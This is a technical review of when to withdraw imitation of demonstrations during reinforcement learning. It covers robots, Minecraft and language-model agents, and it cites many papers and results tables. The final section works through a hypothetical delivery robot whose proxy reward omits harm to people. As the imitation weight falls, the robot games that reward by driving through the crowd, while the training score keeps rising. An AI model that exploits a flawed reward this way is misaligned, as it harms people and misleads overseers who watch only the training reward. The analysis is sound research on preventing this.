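V(s) is the average reward the clone earns from state s onward, measured by running the clone, and H(s) is the entropy of its choices. The clone can be far from optimal, since a poor clone gets a low V, but its preferences within each state must be sound. If the clone uses a bad grip 95% of the time and a good one 5%, the formula assigns the bad grip a value of V + 0.15 and the good one V − 2.80, regardless of what each grip actually achieves.

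Practice can correct this. The agent trains a second critic and takes its own action unless the clone's action has the higher estimate. In simulation, success rose from 50–60% for the clone to 80–100% on most tasks. Dodeja and colleagues also keep an imitation loss during practice, which they report occasionally prevents perfect success but is crucial for safe, smooth movement on real robots.

### What a small gap buys

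The method in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* clones the expert and then practises with a constant KL penalty for leaving the clone. Writing β for the imitation weight, its central theorem is

V* − V_agent ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + β · KL(expert ‖ clone)

Here ε_RL is the amount by which training falls short of the best score on the penalised objective, and the KL divergence is a sum over the steps of an episode. The proof compares the trained agent with the expert. The expert's policy is one candidate solution, and it scores V_E minus the penalty for differing from the clone. The trained agent therefore scores at most ε_RL below this, and V_E is within ε_E of the best possible value.

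The benefit is speed. For a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of practice episodes needed to come within ε of the best is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

H⁶S³A² / (N · ε²)

where N is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations halves the practice. The condition is that the expert's gap is at most ε/2.

That condition limits what the theorem can guarantee about surpassing people. Suppose the best possible total is 100 and the expert averages 95. The smallest ε the theorem covers is then 10, so it guarantees the agent a total of only 90, less than the expert's average, though the agent may do better.

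The result still bears on whether to remove the pull. The proof sets β in proportion to N · ε, so more demonstrations justify a stronger pull and a more exacting target requires a weaker one. With a good enough expert, the designers can therefore hold β constant and need no decay schedule. The clone also never rules an action out. It gives each action a probability of

(times demonstrated + 1) / (visits to the state + A)

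so if the demonstrators chose action A on all 100 visits to a state with four actions, the clone gives it 97.1% and each of the others just under 1%. Action D from the earlier table would then be expensive but not forbidden.

A similar result holds for training from human preferences, where the agent must estimate the reward from comparisons. The rate is the same, but the expert's gap must be at most ε/15.

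### When the demonstrator falls short

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, examined what happens without a near-optimal expert. They call an expert imperfect if small changes to its policy would alter its total reward, or if it has settled at a local optimum that earns less than the best policy. They treat having too few recordings as a separate imperfection.

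They prove that a constant penalty can then shift the agent's final policy away from the best one. Suppose that a policy is a single number x, the total reward is −(x − 10)², and the demonstrator's policy is 6. With a penalty of λ(x − 6)², the agent settles at 8 if λ is 1 and at 9.6 if λ is 0.1, however long it trains. If the demonstrator's policy were 10, the penalty would not change the agent's final policy.

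Their remedy replaces the penalty with a constraint. The agent maximises reward alone, as long as its behaviour stays within a distance d of the demonstrations. In the example, a limit of 3 stops the agent at 9, and any limit of 4 or more lets it reach 10. Jing and colleagues prove that some finite limit always includes the best policy, but this does not help anyone find it. They therefore let the limit grow at every iteration:

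d ← d · (1 + ε)

With ε at 0.002, one of the values tested, the limit d doubles about every 347 iterations. If the agent starts outside the limit, it trains only by imitation until it is inside. As d grows, the demonstrations eventually stop restricting the agent, so the method amounts to complete removal. Unlike a fading penalty, it does not push an agent already inside the limit toward the demonstrations.

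Jing and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards. The agent had one recording, made by a partly trained program rather than a person. The table shows the scores for a four-legged robot, measured with the task's original, more detailed reward.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator | 1,942 |
| Reward only | −2,333 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
| Cloning first, then reward | −5,377 |
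| POfD | −69 |
| Constant penalty | −3,711 |
| Fading penalty | −117 |
| Constraint with a growing limit | 2,646 |

Fading the penalty helped a great deal here, which provides some of the direct evidence that the Keepaway and Lunar Lander experiments lacked. Only the constraint produced an agent better than its demonstrator, though on easier tasks it did about as well as the other methods. In a separate test with a running robot, a growing limit generally beat a fixed one. A large fixed limit made the demonstrations useless, and a very small one lowered the final score.

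### How people fall short

Partly trained programs are convenient as imperfect demonstrators, but their mistakes may not resemble people's. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, suggest that human demonstrations have three properties that older artificial data lacked. Human demonstrations follow narrow paths, without random jitter to show what happens slightly off them. Each action depends on what the person was doing before, as well as on the current state. And people vary their strategy, for example by grasping the same object from different angles.

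Park and Levine built this hypothesis into OCBench, a set of simulated robot tasks whose demonstrations come from scripts. A script picks random waypoints for stages such as grasping and lifting, joins them with smooth curves, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. The scripted data reproduced several puzzling results from work with human recordings. On two tasks, a clone that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, while a clone that committed to 25 actions at once did far better.

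A good demonstrator can still yield a bad base policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* assumes that the expert's choice depends only on the step and the current state, but a person halfway through a plan may not behave that way.

Why a person falls short also matters. Random slips are the easiest to deal with. If the person with twenty choices errs independently each time, an agent that always takes the person's most common action gets all twenty right, even without a reward. Limits of skill don't average out, because someone who reacts too slowly does so in every recording. A robot with faster reactions may still do better than the person once it practises.

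Systematic errors are misjudgements that push a person's actions in a consistent direction. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), ten people who played Lunar Lander tended not to account properly for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. Training a clone on more recordings like these would only reinforce the mistake.

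Some actions only look wrong. The robot operator who swings wide around an absent shelf is making an error, but the same swing is correct if the shelf is there and the robot's sensors miss it. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on inferring goals from behaviour, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk. Long plans cause a similar problem. If someone does 99 days of dull work to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they enjoy dull work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

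Practice can expose slips, limits of skill and systematic errors, but it can't reveal a reason that the reward leaves out.

### Correcting the demonstrator first

If the reward is right and the agent can easily get more practice, designers don't need to correct for the demonstrator's bias in advance. The Keepaway agents that learned from a handicapped teacher finished about as well as the others. Correction is more useful when designers have no reward they trust and want to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do.

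One approach is to have somebody rank the demonstrations. In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which trains a reward model on ranked recordings and gives each one a total score R. The model's probability that recording j beats recording i is

exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

so scores of 5 and 3 imply an 88% chance that the first is better. An agent then trains on the learned score as its reward. If the better recordings are the ones in which a robot gets further, the network can learn that distance is good, and the agent can go further than any demonstrator did. Brown and colleagues' agents often outscored their best demonstration in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, mostly with partly trained agents as demonstrators. As with the reward models used in language training, the score becomes less reliable as the agent's behaviour moves away from the recordings.

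Another approach is to learn how the person errs. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, treat behaviour as the output of a *planner*, a process that turns a description of the world and a reward into a policy. An error such as short-sightedness is part of the planner. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

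They tried two versions. In one, the network first learned from 7,000 examples where the demonstrator's reward was known. In the other, no rewards were known, so the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together.

The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents moving through small grids. Some were optimal, some short-sighted, some over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. Half of them also acted noisily. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal agent earned when it pursued the inferred reward.

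| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisily rational | Learn errors, some rewards known | Learn errors, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Gives in to temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Optimal but noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Gives in to temptation, and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

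Learning the errors beat both fixed assumptions on average. The last column shows how much using a neural network hurt performance, by replacing it with an exact calculation that does not try to learn the demonstrator's errors. For every demonstrator without noise, this did better than learning the errors with some rewards known. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the errors, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases. The exact calculation did very badly with some noisy demonstrators, so ignoring random slips can be worse than ignoring a systematic error.

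Any model of human error will be somewhat wrong, and Hong and colleagues asked how much that matters. Their pessimistic result is that, with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the recordings, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their optimistic result is

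expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL(person ‖ model)

Here the error is in the numbers that describe the reward, and c measures how sharply the evidence favours one set of these numbers over nearby sets. Halving the divergence between the model and the person halves the bound.

This requires people's choices to respond to reward in a regular way. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but in their experiments the reward error shrank as the model of human behavior improved. This held in the Lunar Lander test, where they cloned the ten players' behavior and moved the assumed model step by step toward the clone. That test was easy because the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad.

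The bounds can also be very loose. If a short-sighted person has a discount factor of 0.9 but the model assumes 0.99, the formula allows a divergence of up to 720 with four actions and rewards of at most 1, which is too large to help a designer judge the error.

### Telling goals from errors

Recordings generally do not identify a single reward, although Hong and colleagues assume they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows why. Behaviour results from a goal and a planner together, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. A competent person pursuing a goal acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. For any goal, there is also a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed actions. No number of recordings can distinguish these explanations, because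 they all imply the same actions.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. A true account of a person has to include all the quirks of human planning, which makes it long. The perverse account is barely longer than the competent one, since it only reverses two signs. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot rule out explanations that would lead an agent to act terribly.

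Such ties are often harmless in science, but they matter when an agent acts on a person's goals. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post that builds on the result, notes that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally good for making predictions. For a robot, recordings from the same room fit two explanations that require different actions. If the operator dislikes going near a certain spot, the robot should keep swinging wide of it, but if the operator wrongly remembers a shelf there, the robot should stop doing so.

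Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility of inferring goals, but say it needs simple "normative" assumptions that nobody can deduce from observation alone. Shah and colleagues supply some by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that the person is either close to optimal or has known goals in some of the tasks. The first assumption is not enough by itself, because a perverse planner can also be the same in every task. When they left out the initial training on an optimal agent, the version of their method without known rewards fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

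Correcting a demonstrator's errors can thus require assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which is the assumption that correction was meant to replace. Shah and colleagues use a weaker form of this assumption that is more plausible than perfect rationality, but it is least likely to hold for the demonstrators who most need correcting.

Building specific knowledge of psychology into a program can help it infer what imperfect demonstrators want. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a program that models her as rational apart from random noise wrongly infers, with high confidence, that she doesn't care about the paper. A program whose designers also built in people's tendency to overvalue immediate comfort never draws that conclusion.

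Rankings also bring in outside information, since whoever ranks the recordings has to know what counts as better. A reward function does too. The agent can use it to measure how far an operator falls short by that standard, but not to tell whether the reward function leaves something out. For the robot arm, the designers could ask the operator why they swing wide and check whether the shelf is there.

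## What happens when imitation is withdrawn and the reward is right

Suppose the designers of the robot arm have checked that the shelf is gone and that the reward covers everything they care about. An agent that already maximised this reward perfectly would need no demonstrations, but a real agent still has to learn, and the timing of the withdrawal affects its learning. If imitation ends too early, the agent may lose skills before it has had a chance to use them, or follow a critic that is not yet reliable. If imitation ends too late, the agent spends much of its training near the demonstrator's level.

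### Comparing schedules

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested several schedules on the same agent. Their teacher was a trained agent with a smaller network, not a person. It supplied its action probabilities in whatever state the learner reached, which a recording cannot do. Training minimised

reinforcement learning loss + λ · H(teacher, learner)

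λ is the imitation weight, and H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the learner gives less probability to the actions the teacher favours. The agents trained on 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, including mazes, foraging and laser tag, and a score of 100 means human-level performance on all of them. In the table, "total pull" is the average imitation weight multiplied by the number of frames, in billions, for which it applied.

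| Imitation weight | Total pull | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | – | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Zero throughout | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| From 1 to zero over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to zero over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to zero over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 1 to zero over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to zero over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
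| From 2 to zero over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant at 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Adjusted by performance | varied | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, every agent with a teacher scored about 40, so the early results did not show which schedule would do best. By the end, the agents with a constant pull toward their teacher had barely passed it and were more than ten points behind the agent trained without a teacher. The best schedules for withdrawing the pull beat the agent trained without a teacher by almost nine points.

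The slow schedules lost most of the benefit, even though they also reached zero. Having less time to practice without the teacher's influence may explain much of this. The agent without a teacher needed about 6.7 billion frames to go from a score of 40 to 51.9, and an agent whose teacher's influence ends at 4 billion frames has only 6 billion left. But the schedule that fell from 2 to zero over 2 billion frames left plenty of time and still ended at 51.5, so strong early influence from the teacher may also have a lasting effect. Each score is the average of the best three agents in a population, and small differences between schedules may be due to chance.

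The last row shows a withdrawal triggered by performance. Schmitt and colleagues trained a population of agents in parallel. Each agent periodically compared its score with that of another agent chosen at random and, if the other was clearly better, copied its network and settings. The program also made small random changes to the settings, including the imitation weight. Lower weights spread once agents with less imitation did better, and the weight became negligible after about 2 billion frames. The result was 3.9 points below the best fixed schedule, but the method didn't require finding a schedule by trial and error.

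The researchers also gave the learner a separate expert for each task, which raised its final score to 73.8. On a laser-tag task with a single opponent, the expert had learned almost nothing because rewards were so rare, and the imitation weight for that expert quickly fell to zero. The learner still mastered the task, using what it had learned from the expert on a version with three opponents. But across all the tasks, giving each expert its own weight had a negligible advantage over using one shared weight that changed during training. A constant shared weight again did poorly. At least in this experiment, reducing the imitation weight over time mattered far more than adjusting it for each expert.

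Later projects have simply stopped imitation at a set point. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a 265-million-parameter agent that learned partly from a 23-million-parameter teacher for its first four billion training steps, then continued without a teacher. The teacher had also learned by reinforcement learning, not from people.

### Skills lost before they earn anything

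A correct reward protects a skill only if the agent uses the skill often enough to be rewarded for it. Suppose a cloned policy completes the second stage of a task in one attempt out of ten, but seldom gets through the first stage. Practice on the first stage changes the same network that produces the second-stage behaviour. If this lowers second-stage success to one in a thousand, the agent will need about 1,000 attempts at that stage, instead of ten, to get a reward. Researchers call this loss of an earlier skill *catastrophic forgetting*.

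Minecraft is a good test because its tools have to be made in a long sequence. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) cloned a policy from about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained a second network on 1,962 hours of labelled play to infer the actions. The cloned policy played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for proficient hired players. But learning from scratch was close to hopeless, since collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. Reinforcement learning that started from the clone produced an agent that could craft diamond tools, which takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes.

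During that stage, a KL penalty kept the agent close to a frozen copy of the clone, and the penalty's weight shrank as training went on. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only the early items in the sequence, such as logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers thought it had forgotten the later skills while reinforcement learning was still improving the earlier ones. This is good evidence against removing the penalty at the start of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that the penalty had to fade, because the experiment compared a fading penalty with no penalty.

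How much an agent forgets seems to depend on how far it moves from its original policy. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on a new task and measured how much of their older abilities they lost. The KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicted this loss well. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training that reached the same performance on the new task. Its updates reweight answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point. An agent may therefore stay fairly close to its base policy even when β is zero, whereas imitating an unfamiliar expert can move it further away. However, the older abilities belonged to other tasks, so a reward for the new task alone is incomplete if designers want to preserve them.

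### When the demonstrations are gone

In Minecraft, the anchor was a frozen network. What an imitation loss preserves depends instead on the data used to compute it. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied agents that learn from recordings and then practise after the designers have deleted them, perhaps because of storage, privacy or licensing. If the imitation loss stays on, the agent can only imitate its own recent actions.

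Their main agents separate the base policy from the part that decides. The base policy is a *flow* network, which turns random noise into an action and can represent several distinct ways of doing the same thing. They tested three algorithms:

- **IFQL** draws 32 or 64 actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest value estimate.
- **QC** does the same with sequences of five actions.
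- **FQL** trains a separate actor to choose actions with high value estimates, with a penalty of α times the squared distance from the base policy's action.

Continued cloning can quickly narrow such a base policy. Suppose 20% of IFQL's proposals use a certain grip and the critic overrates it. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 32 proposals uses that grip, so the agent will almost always choose it. A base policy retrained on those choices would propose little else, leaving the critic few alternatives to compare.

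Islam and colleagues trained each agent on recordings for a million updates, then deleted the recordings and let the agent practise for another million steps. "Freezing" means ending the imitation loss and leaving the base policy unchanged while the critic, and FQL's actor, continue to learn. Freezing did better than continued cloning for all three algorithms, on average over 35 simulated tasks. The table shows the final success rate, in per cent, by when cloning stopped.

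| Practice steps before cloning stopped | Arranging two cubes | Ant robot dribbling a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 71 |
| 200,000 | 71 | 49 |
| 500,000 | 53 | 50 |
| 800,000 | 61 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 (never stopped) | 40 | 19 |

Stopping immediately worked best, but even stopping after 800,000 steps recovered part of the loss. The paper doesn't specify which algorithm produced these figures. For FQL, it reports zero success on both tasks with continued cloning, and 98% and 30% with freezing. FQL's ant result has an error of about 21 points either way. The evidence that stopping helps is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much it helps.

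IFQL and FQL both collapsed at every cloning weight tested, from a tenth of the default to ten times the default. Changing the weight should have little effect on IFQL, because its base policy learns only from the imitation loss and the optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Lowering the base policy's learning rate would have been a stricter test of whether slower cloning is safe.

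Filling the agent's memory with 25,000 steps of its pretrained behaviour before practice prevented the drop to near zero, presumably because the loss then trained the agent to copy something closer to its original behaviour. Freezing still gave much better final results.

### What the agent kept

These results support ending the imitation loss, but the successful agents stayed biased toward the demonstrations throughout. IFQL could take only actions that the frozen base policy proposed, which is a stricter constraint than GSBR's growing penalty. FQL's objective included a term that pulled the actor toward the base policy, and the term's weight α stayed constant throughout practice. When Islam and colleagues removed that term and trained the actor on value estimates alone, success fell to zero on both tasks, even though the reward was unchanged.

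The base policy also had to be able to represent more than one kind of behaviour. When the researchers replaced IFQL's flow network with a Gaussian policy, which spreads its actions around a single average, freezing no longer worked. ReBRAC, an older algorithm with a Gaussian actor, collapsed whether or not cloning continued. It had no separate base policy to preserve, so this case comes closest to removing the bias altogether. The agent could still improve when the researchers replaced IFQL's method of training the critic with a more standard one. A diffusion model, which can also represent several behaviours, worked as a frozen base policy too.

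Most of the recordings came from artificial policies, but the researchers also tested human data, using RoboMimic recordings of a robot arm lifting a cube and putting a can in a bin. Six operators, ranging from inexperienced to experienced, each supplied 50 demonstrations per task. Continued cloning again led to collapse, while freezing let the agents improve and match the results of agents that kept the recordings. The operators' uneven skill therefore did not prevent the agent from preserving what it had learned from them. However, all 300 demonstrations for each task were successful, so the test covered clumsy or roundabout human behaviour but not outright failure.

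Freezing the base policy also worked with deliberately poor artificial data, and IFQL still improved on its initial performance. A bad demonstrator can still provide a useful range of movements, and a critic trained on the right reward can learn which of them to use. This fails if the range omits the action the task needs. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the base policy may also have to change if the environment changes substantially after pretraining.

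### Whether the critic is ready

The collapse under continued cloning eventually affected the critic, although the imitation loss never trains it directly. Within the first 100,000 practice steps, the base policy became much worse at predicting recorded actions it had not trained on. Its actions became less varied, the agent visited a narrower range of situations, and the critic's estimates for the best and worst recorded attempts moved closer together. Islam and colleagues believe each change caused the next, until the critic lacked the varied experience it needed. They ruled out one alternative explanation, outdated optimiser statistics from pretraining, because resetting those statistics recovered nothing.

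A critic can also be unready because it has learned to predict the demonstrators' results instead of the agent's. If demonstrators usually failed from a certain position, the critic gives that position a low value, even if the agent could now succeed from it. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore pretrain only the actor, using behaviour cloning. They keep the recordings and briefly train a new critic on them before the agent starts to practise. This warm-up takes about 0.5% of the training steps.

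The new critic generally matched or outperformed one inherited from pretraining. The gain was largest on some difficult artificial tasks. On a button puzzle, for example, FQL's final success rate rose from under 40% to about 70%. On human RoboMimic demonstrations, the inherited critic usually did as well as the new one, though the new critic clearly improved one algorithm's performance on one task.

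Later performance was generally worse when the researchers let the actor keep imitating until the new critic had finished its warm-up than when the critic guided the actor from the beginning of the warm-up, although waiting would seem safer. A critic can apparently become useful quickly when the reward is right and recordings are still available. That weakens the case for a long delay before withdrawing imitation, but it doesn't justify deleting the recordings, because the new critic learned from them.

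### Fading expert examples in language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have recently returned to withdrawing imitation gradually. The demonstrations come mostly from larger models, so these experiments test whether to withdraw imitation of another model rather than of a person.

In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about spreadsheets and databases by writing code, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the expert. Like CHORD, their method mixes an imitation loss and a reinforcement learning loss. The weights are γ and 1 − γ, and γ falls smoothly from 0.9 to 0.05, so imitation goes from 9 times the weight of reinforcement learning to about a nineteenth of it. The method samples four answers to each question. If all are right or all are wrong, comparing them doesn't show what to improve, so for that question the model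 learns only from the expert's solution.

In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, training was stable only when the imitation weight γ decreased over time. With γ fixed at zero, the reward for correct answers fell almost continuously. At 0.2, it rose unsteadily and then collapsed. At a high fixed value, it rose briefly and then declined, while the model's choices became much less varied. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't find enough good solutions without an expert, but that prolonged imitation restricts it to the expert's way of thinking.

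Combining imitation with reinforcement learning and gradually fading out the imitation averaged 68.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for imitation alone, 58.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 63.4% for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The lower score for the two-stage method suggests that imitation should not be withdrawn abruptly, although the two-stage runs were unstable and the researchers had to pick a good checkpoint from many trials. The reward was only approximately right, because another language model judged the answers. A second judge gave very similar scores, which makes it less likely that the agent had learned to exploit the first.

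*PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) phases out imitation of the expert's reasoning but only reduces imitation of its tool calls. The agents use software tools over several turns, and the expert examples come mainly from the model Qwen3-235B. The training program divides the reasoning in each turn into meaningful segments, such as restating the task or choosing a tool. During the first fifth of training, the agent imitates all the usable segments. It then imitates at most the first three, then the first two, then the first one and finally none. It imitates complete tool calls throughout training, but their weight falls from 0.8 toward 0.2.

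The table compares schedules for a model with 4 billion parameters. The score combines how many parts of a problem the agent solves with how few tool calls it needs.

| Imitation of reasoning | Imitation of tool calls | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weight reduced | 27.7 |
| Shortened by number of tokens | Weight reduced | 29.9 |
| Constant | Weight reduced | 30.6 |
| Shortened by segment | None | 31.2 |
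| Shortened by segment | Constant | 32.8 |
| Shortened by segment | Weight reduced | 33.2 |

Gradually withdrawing the reasoning scored 2.6 points higher than imitating it throughout, but only when the cuts fell between segments. Cutting by token count, which can stop in the middle of a thought, did slightly worse than no withdrawal. For tool calls, reducing the weight on imitation added just 0.4 points, which could easily be chance in a single evaluation run. Continuing to imitate tool calls may do little harm because they have to follow an exact format, whereas there are many good ways to reason.

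Fading imitation was not enough by itself. Du and colleagues also gave the model the expert's example as context when calculating its reinforcement learning updates, but not when it generated its own attempts. With that context, adding the fading imitation loss raised scores on two benchmarks. Without the context, adding the loss lowered the score on one benchmark from 31.6 to 30.2 and slightly raised the average on the other.

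Neither schedule removes imitation completely, since γ stops at 0.05 and the weight on tool calls stays near 0.2. The comparisons show that strong imitation should be weakened during training, but not whether the small remaining weight still helps at the end.

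## What happens when imitation is withdrawn and the reward is wrong

Designers can miss a mistake in the reward. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a crowded hall. It can go around the crowd, along its edge or straight through it. The designers reward it for time saved and forget to penalize knocking people over. They clone the base policy from human couriers, who go straight through about once in a thousand crossings.

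| Route | Base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the crowd | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Along the edge | 29.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Straight through | 0.1% | 2 | −10 |

For 99.9% of what the couriers do, the two rewards agree exactly. The exponential formula for the regularised objective gives the robot's best policy at each imitation weight β:

| β | Around | Edge | Through | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
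|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 74.5% | 1.8% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | 81.6% | 14.9% | 1.11 | −0.67 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.99 | −9.85 |

Reducing β somewhat helps, because the couriers are too cautious about the edge. The true reward peaks at 0.57 when β is about 0.55. When β falls below about 0.34, the robot does worse than the couriers, which is reward hacking, and when β reaches zero it always goes straight through. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so designers who watch only the training reward see steady progress.

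The collapse is sudden because the odds of each route depend exponentially on 1/β. The odds of going through the crowd instead of along its edge are 1 to 299 under the base policy, 1 to 110 at β = 1, about 1 to 5 at β = 0.25 and 74 to 1 at β = 0.1. If β halves every 1,000 training steps, a robot whose policy keeps up with the schedule would go from its best result to worse than the couriers in about 720 steps.

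### Why better value estimates do not help

A perfect critic trained on the proxy reward values going straight through at 2 and taking the edge at 1, so the Q-filter would end imitation in the state where the reward is wrong. A less accurate critic might keep people safer. If it valued going straight through at only 0.5, imitation of the couriers who took the edge would continue until further practice corrected the estimate.

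Training several critics and distrusting actions on which they disagree doesn't solve the problem either. Their disagreement reflects a lack of data, so after enough practice they would all agree on 2. The population method that Schmitt and colleagues used in their 3D worlds has a similar weakness because it copies settings from agents with higher scores. Here a lower imitation weight always brings a higher proxy score, so the population's imitation weights would drift toward zero. When value estimates converge, the critic predicts the training reward well, but that reward may still be wrong.

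The demonstrations contain some evidence on that point, because the couriers avoided the middle of the crowd 999 times in 1,000 for reasons that nobody wrote into the reward. How strongly training needs to pull the policy toward their behaviour depends on how far the proxy reward can be trusted.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive how strong the pull should be from the quality of the proxy reward. They argue that designers usually picture typical behaviour and choose a reward that tracks their goal under that behaviour. For instance, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive as usual.

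To make "typical behaviour" precise, they use the *occupancy measure*, which records how much of its time a policy spends taking each action in each state:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · expected sum of γᵗ over the steps t at which the agent takes a in s

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first step counts for 0.1, the second for 0.09 and so on. A robot that spends its first step in a corridor and every later step in the hall has an occupancy of 0.1 for the corridor and 0.9 for the hall. A policy's total discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the average reward under its occupancy measure.

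Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy *r-correlated* if the two rewards have a correlation r above zero over the base policy's occupancy measure. This correlation is the average product of the two rewards after subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Situations that the base policy never reaches don't affect r, so the two rewards may differ there by any amount. In the robot example, r is 0.74, but it would be 1 if the couriers never went straight through.

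The definition also covers rewards that a network learns from human ratings. If the network's average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9.

### Deriving the bound

Write T for the standardised true reward and P for the standardised proxy. The proxy splits into a part that the true reward explains and a remainder e:

P = r · T + e

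Under the base policy, e has variance 1 − r² but is harmless because it averages zero. An agent that maximises P will seek out situations where e is high, so the harm depends on how much the agent can raise the average of e by moving away from the base policy.

Let μ be the agent's occupancy measure and μ₀ the base policy's. Because e averages zero under μ₀, its average under μ is the sum of (μ − μ₀) · e. Multiply and divide each term by √μ₀ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares:

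average of e under μ ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ², where χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

The quantity χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, is another measure of how far the agent has moved from the base policy. Substituting the limit on e into the split gives the theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]

Each gain is the rise in average reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward. An agent that maximises the right-hand side cannot do worse than the base policy, because keeping the base policy already scores zero. The agent must not take any action that the base policy never takes.

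The factor √(1 − r²) sets the penalty. It is 0.87 when r is 0.5, 0.44 when r is 0.9, 0.14 when r is 0.99 and zero only when r is exactly 1. The factor depends on the quality of the reward, which further training does not improve. The theorem therefore does not support a schedule that reduces the weight to zero because many steps have passed or the value estimates have converged.

For the robot, the theorem gives these guarantees:

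| β | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.22 | +0.27 |
| 0.25 | −1.12 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −13.1 | −10.1 |

The true reward has risen whenever the right-hand side is positive, but it may also have risen when the right-hand side is negative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct, for every r between 0 and 1, a case in which a policy improves both rewards although no policy can make the bound positive. So the theorem does not prove that complete withdrawal always ends badly. An agent with a poor proxy may do well if optimisation happens not to lead it into situations where the proxy is wrong, but its designers have no guarantee of that.

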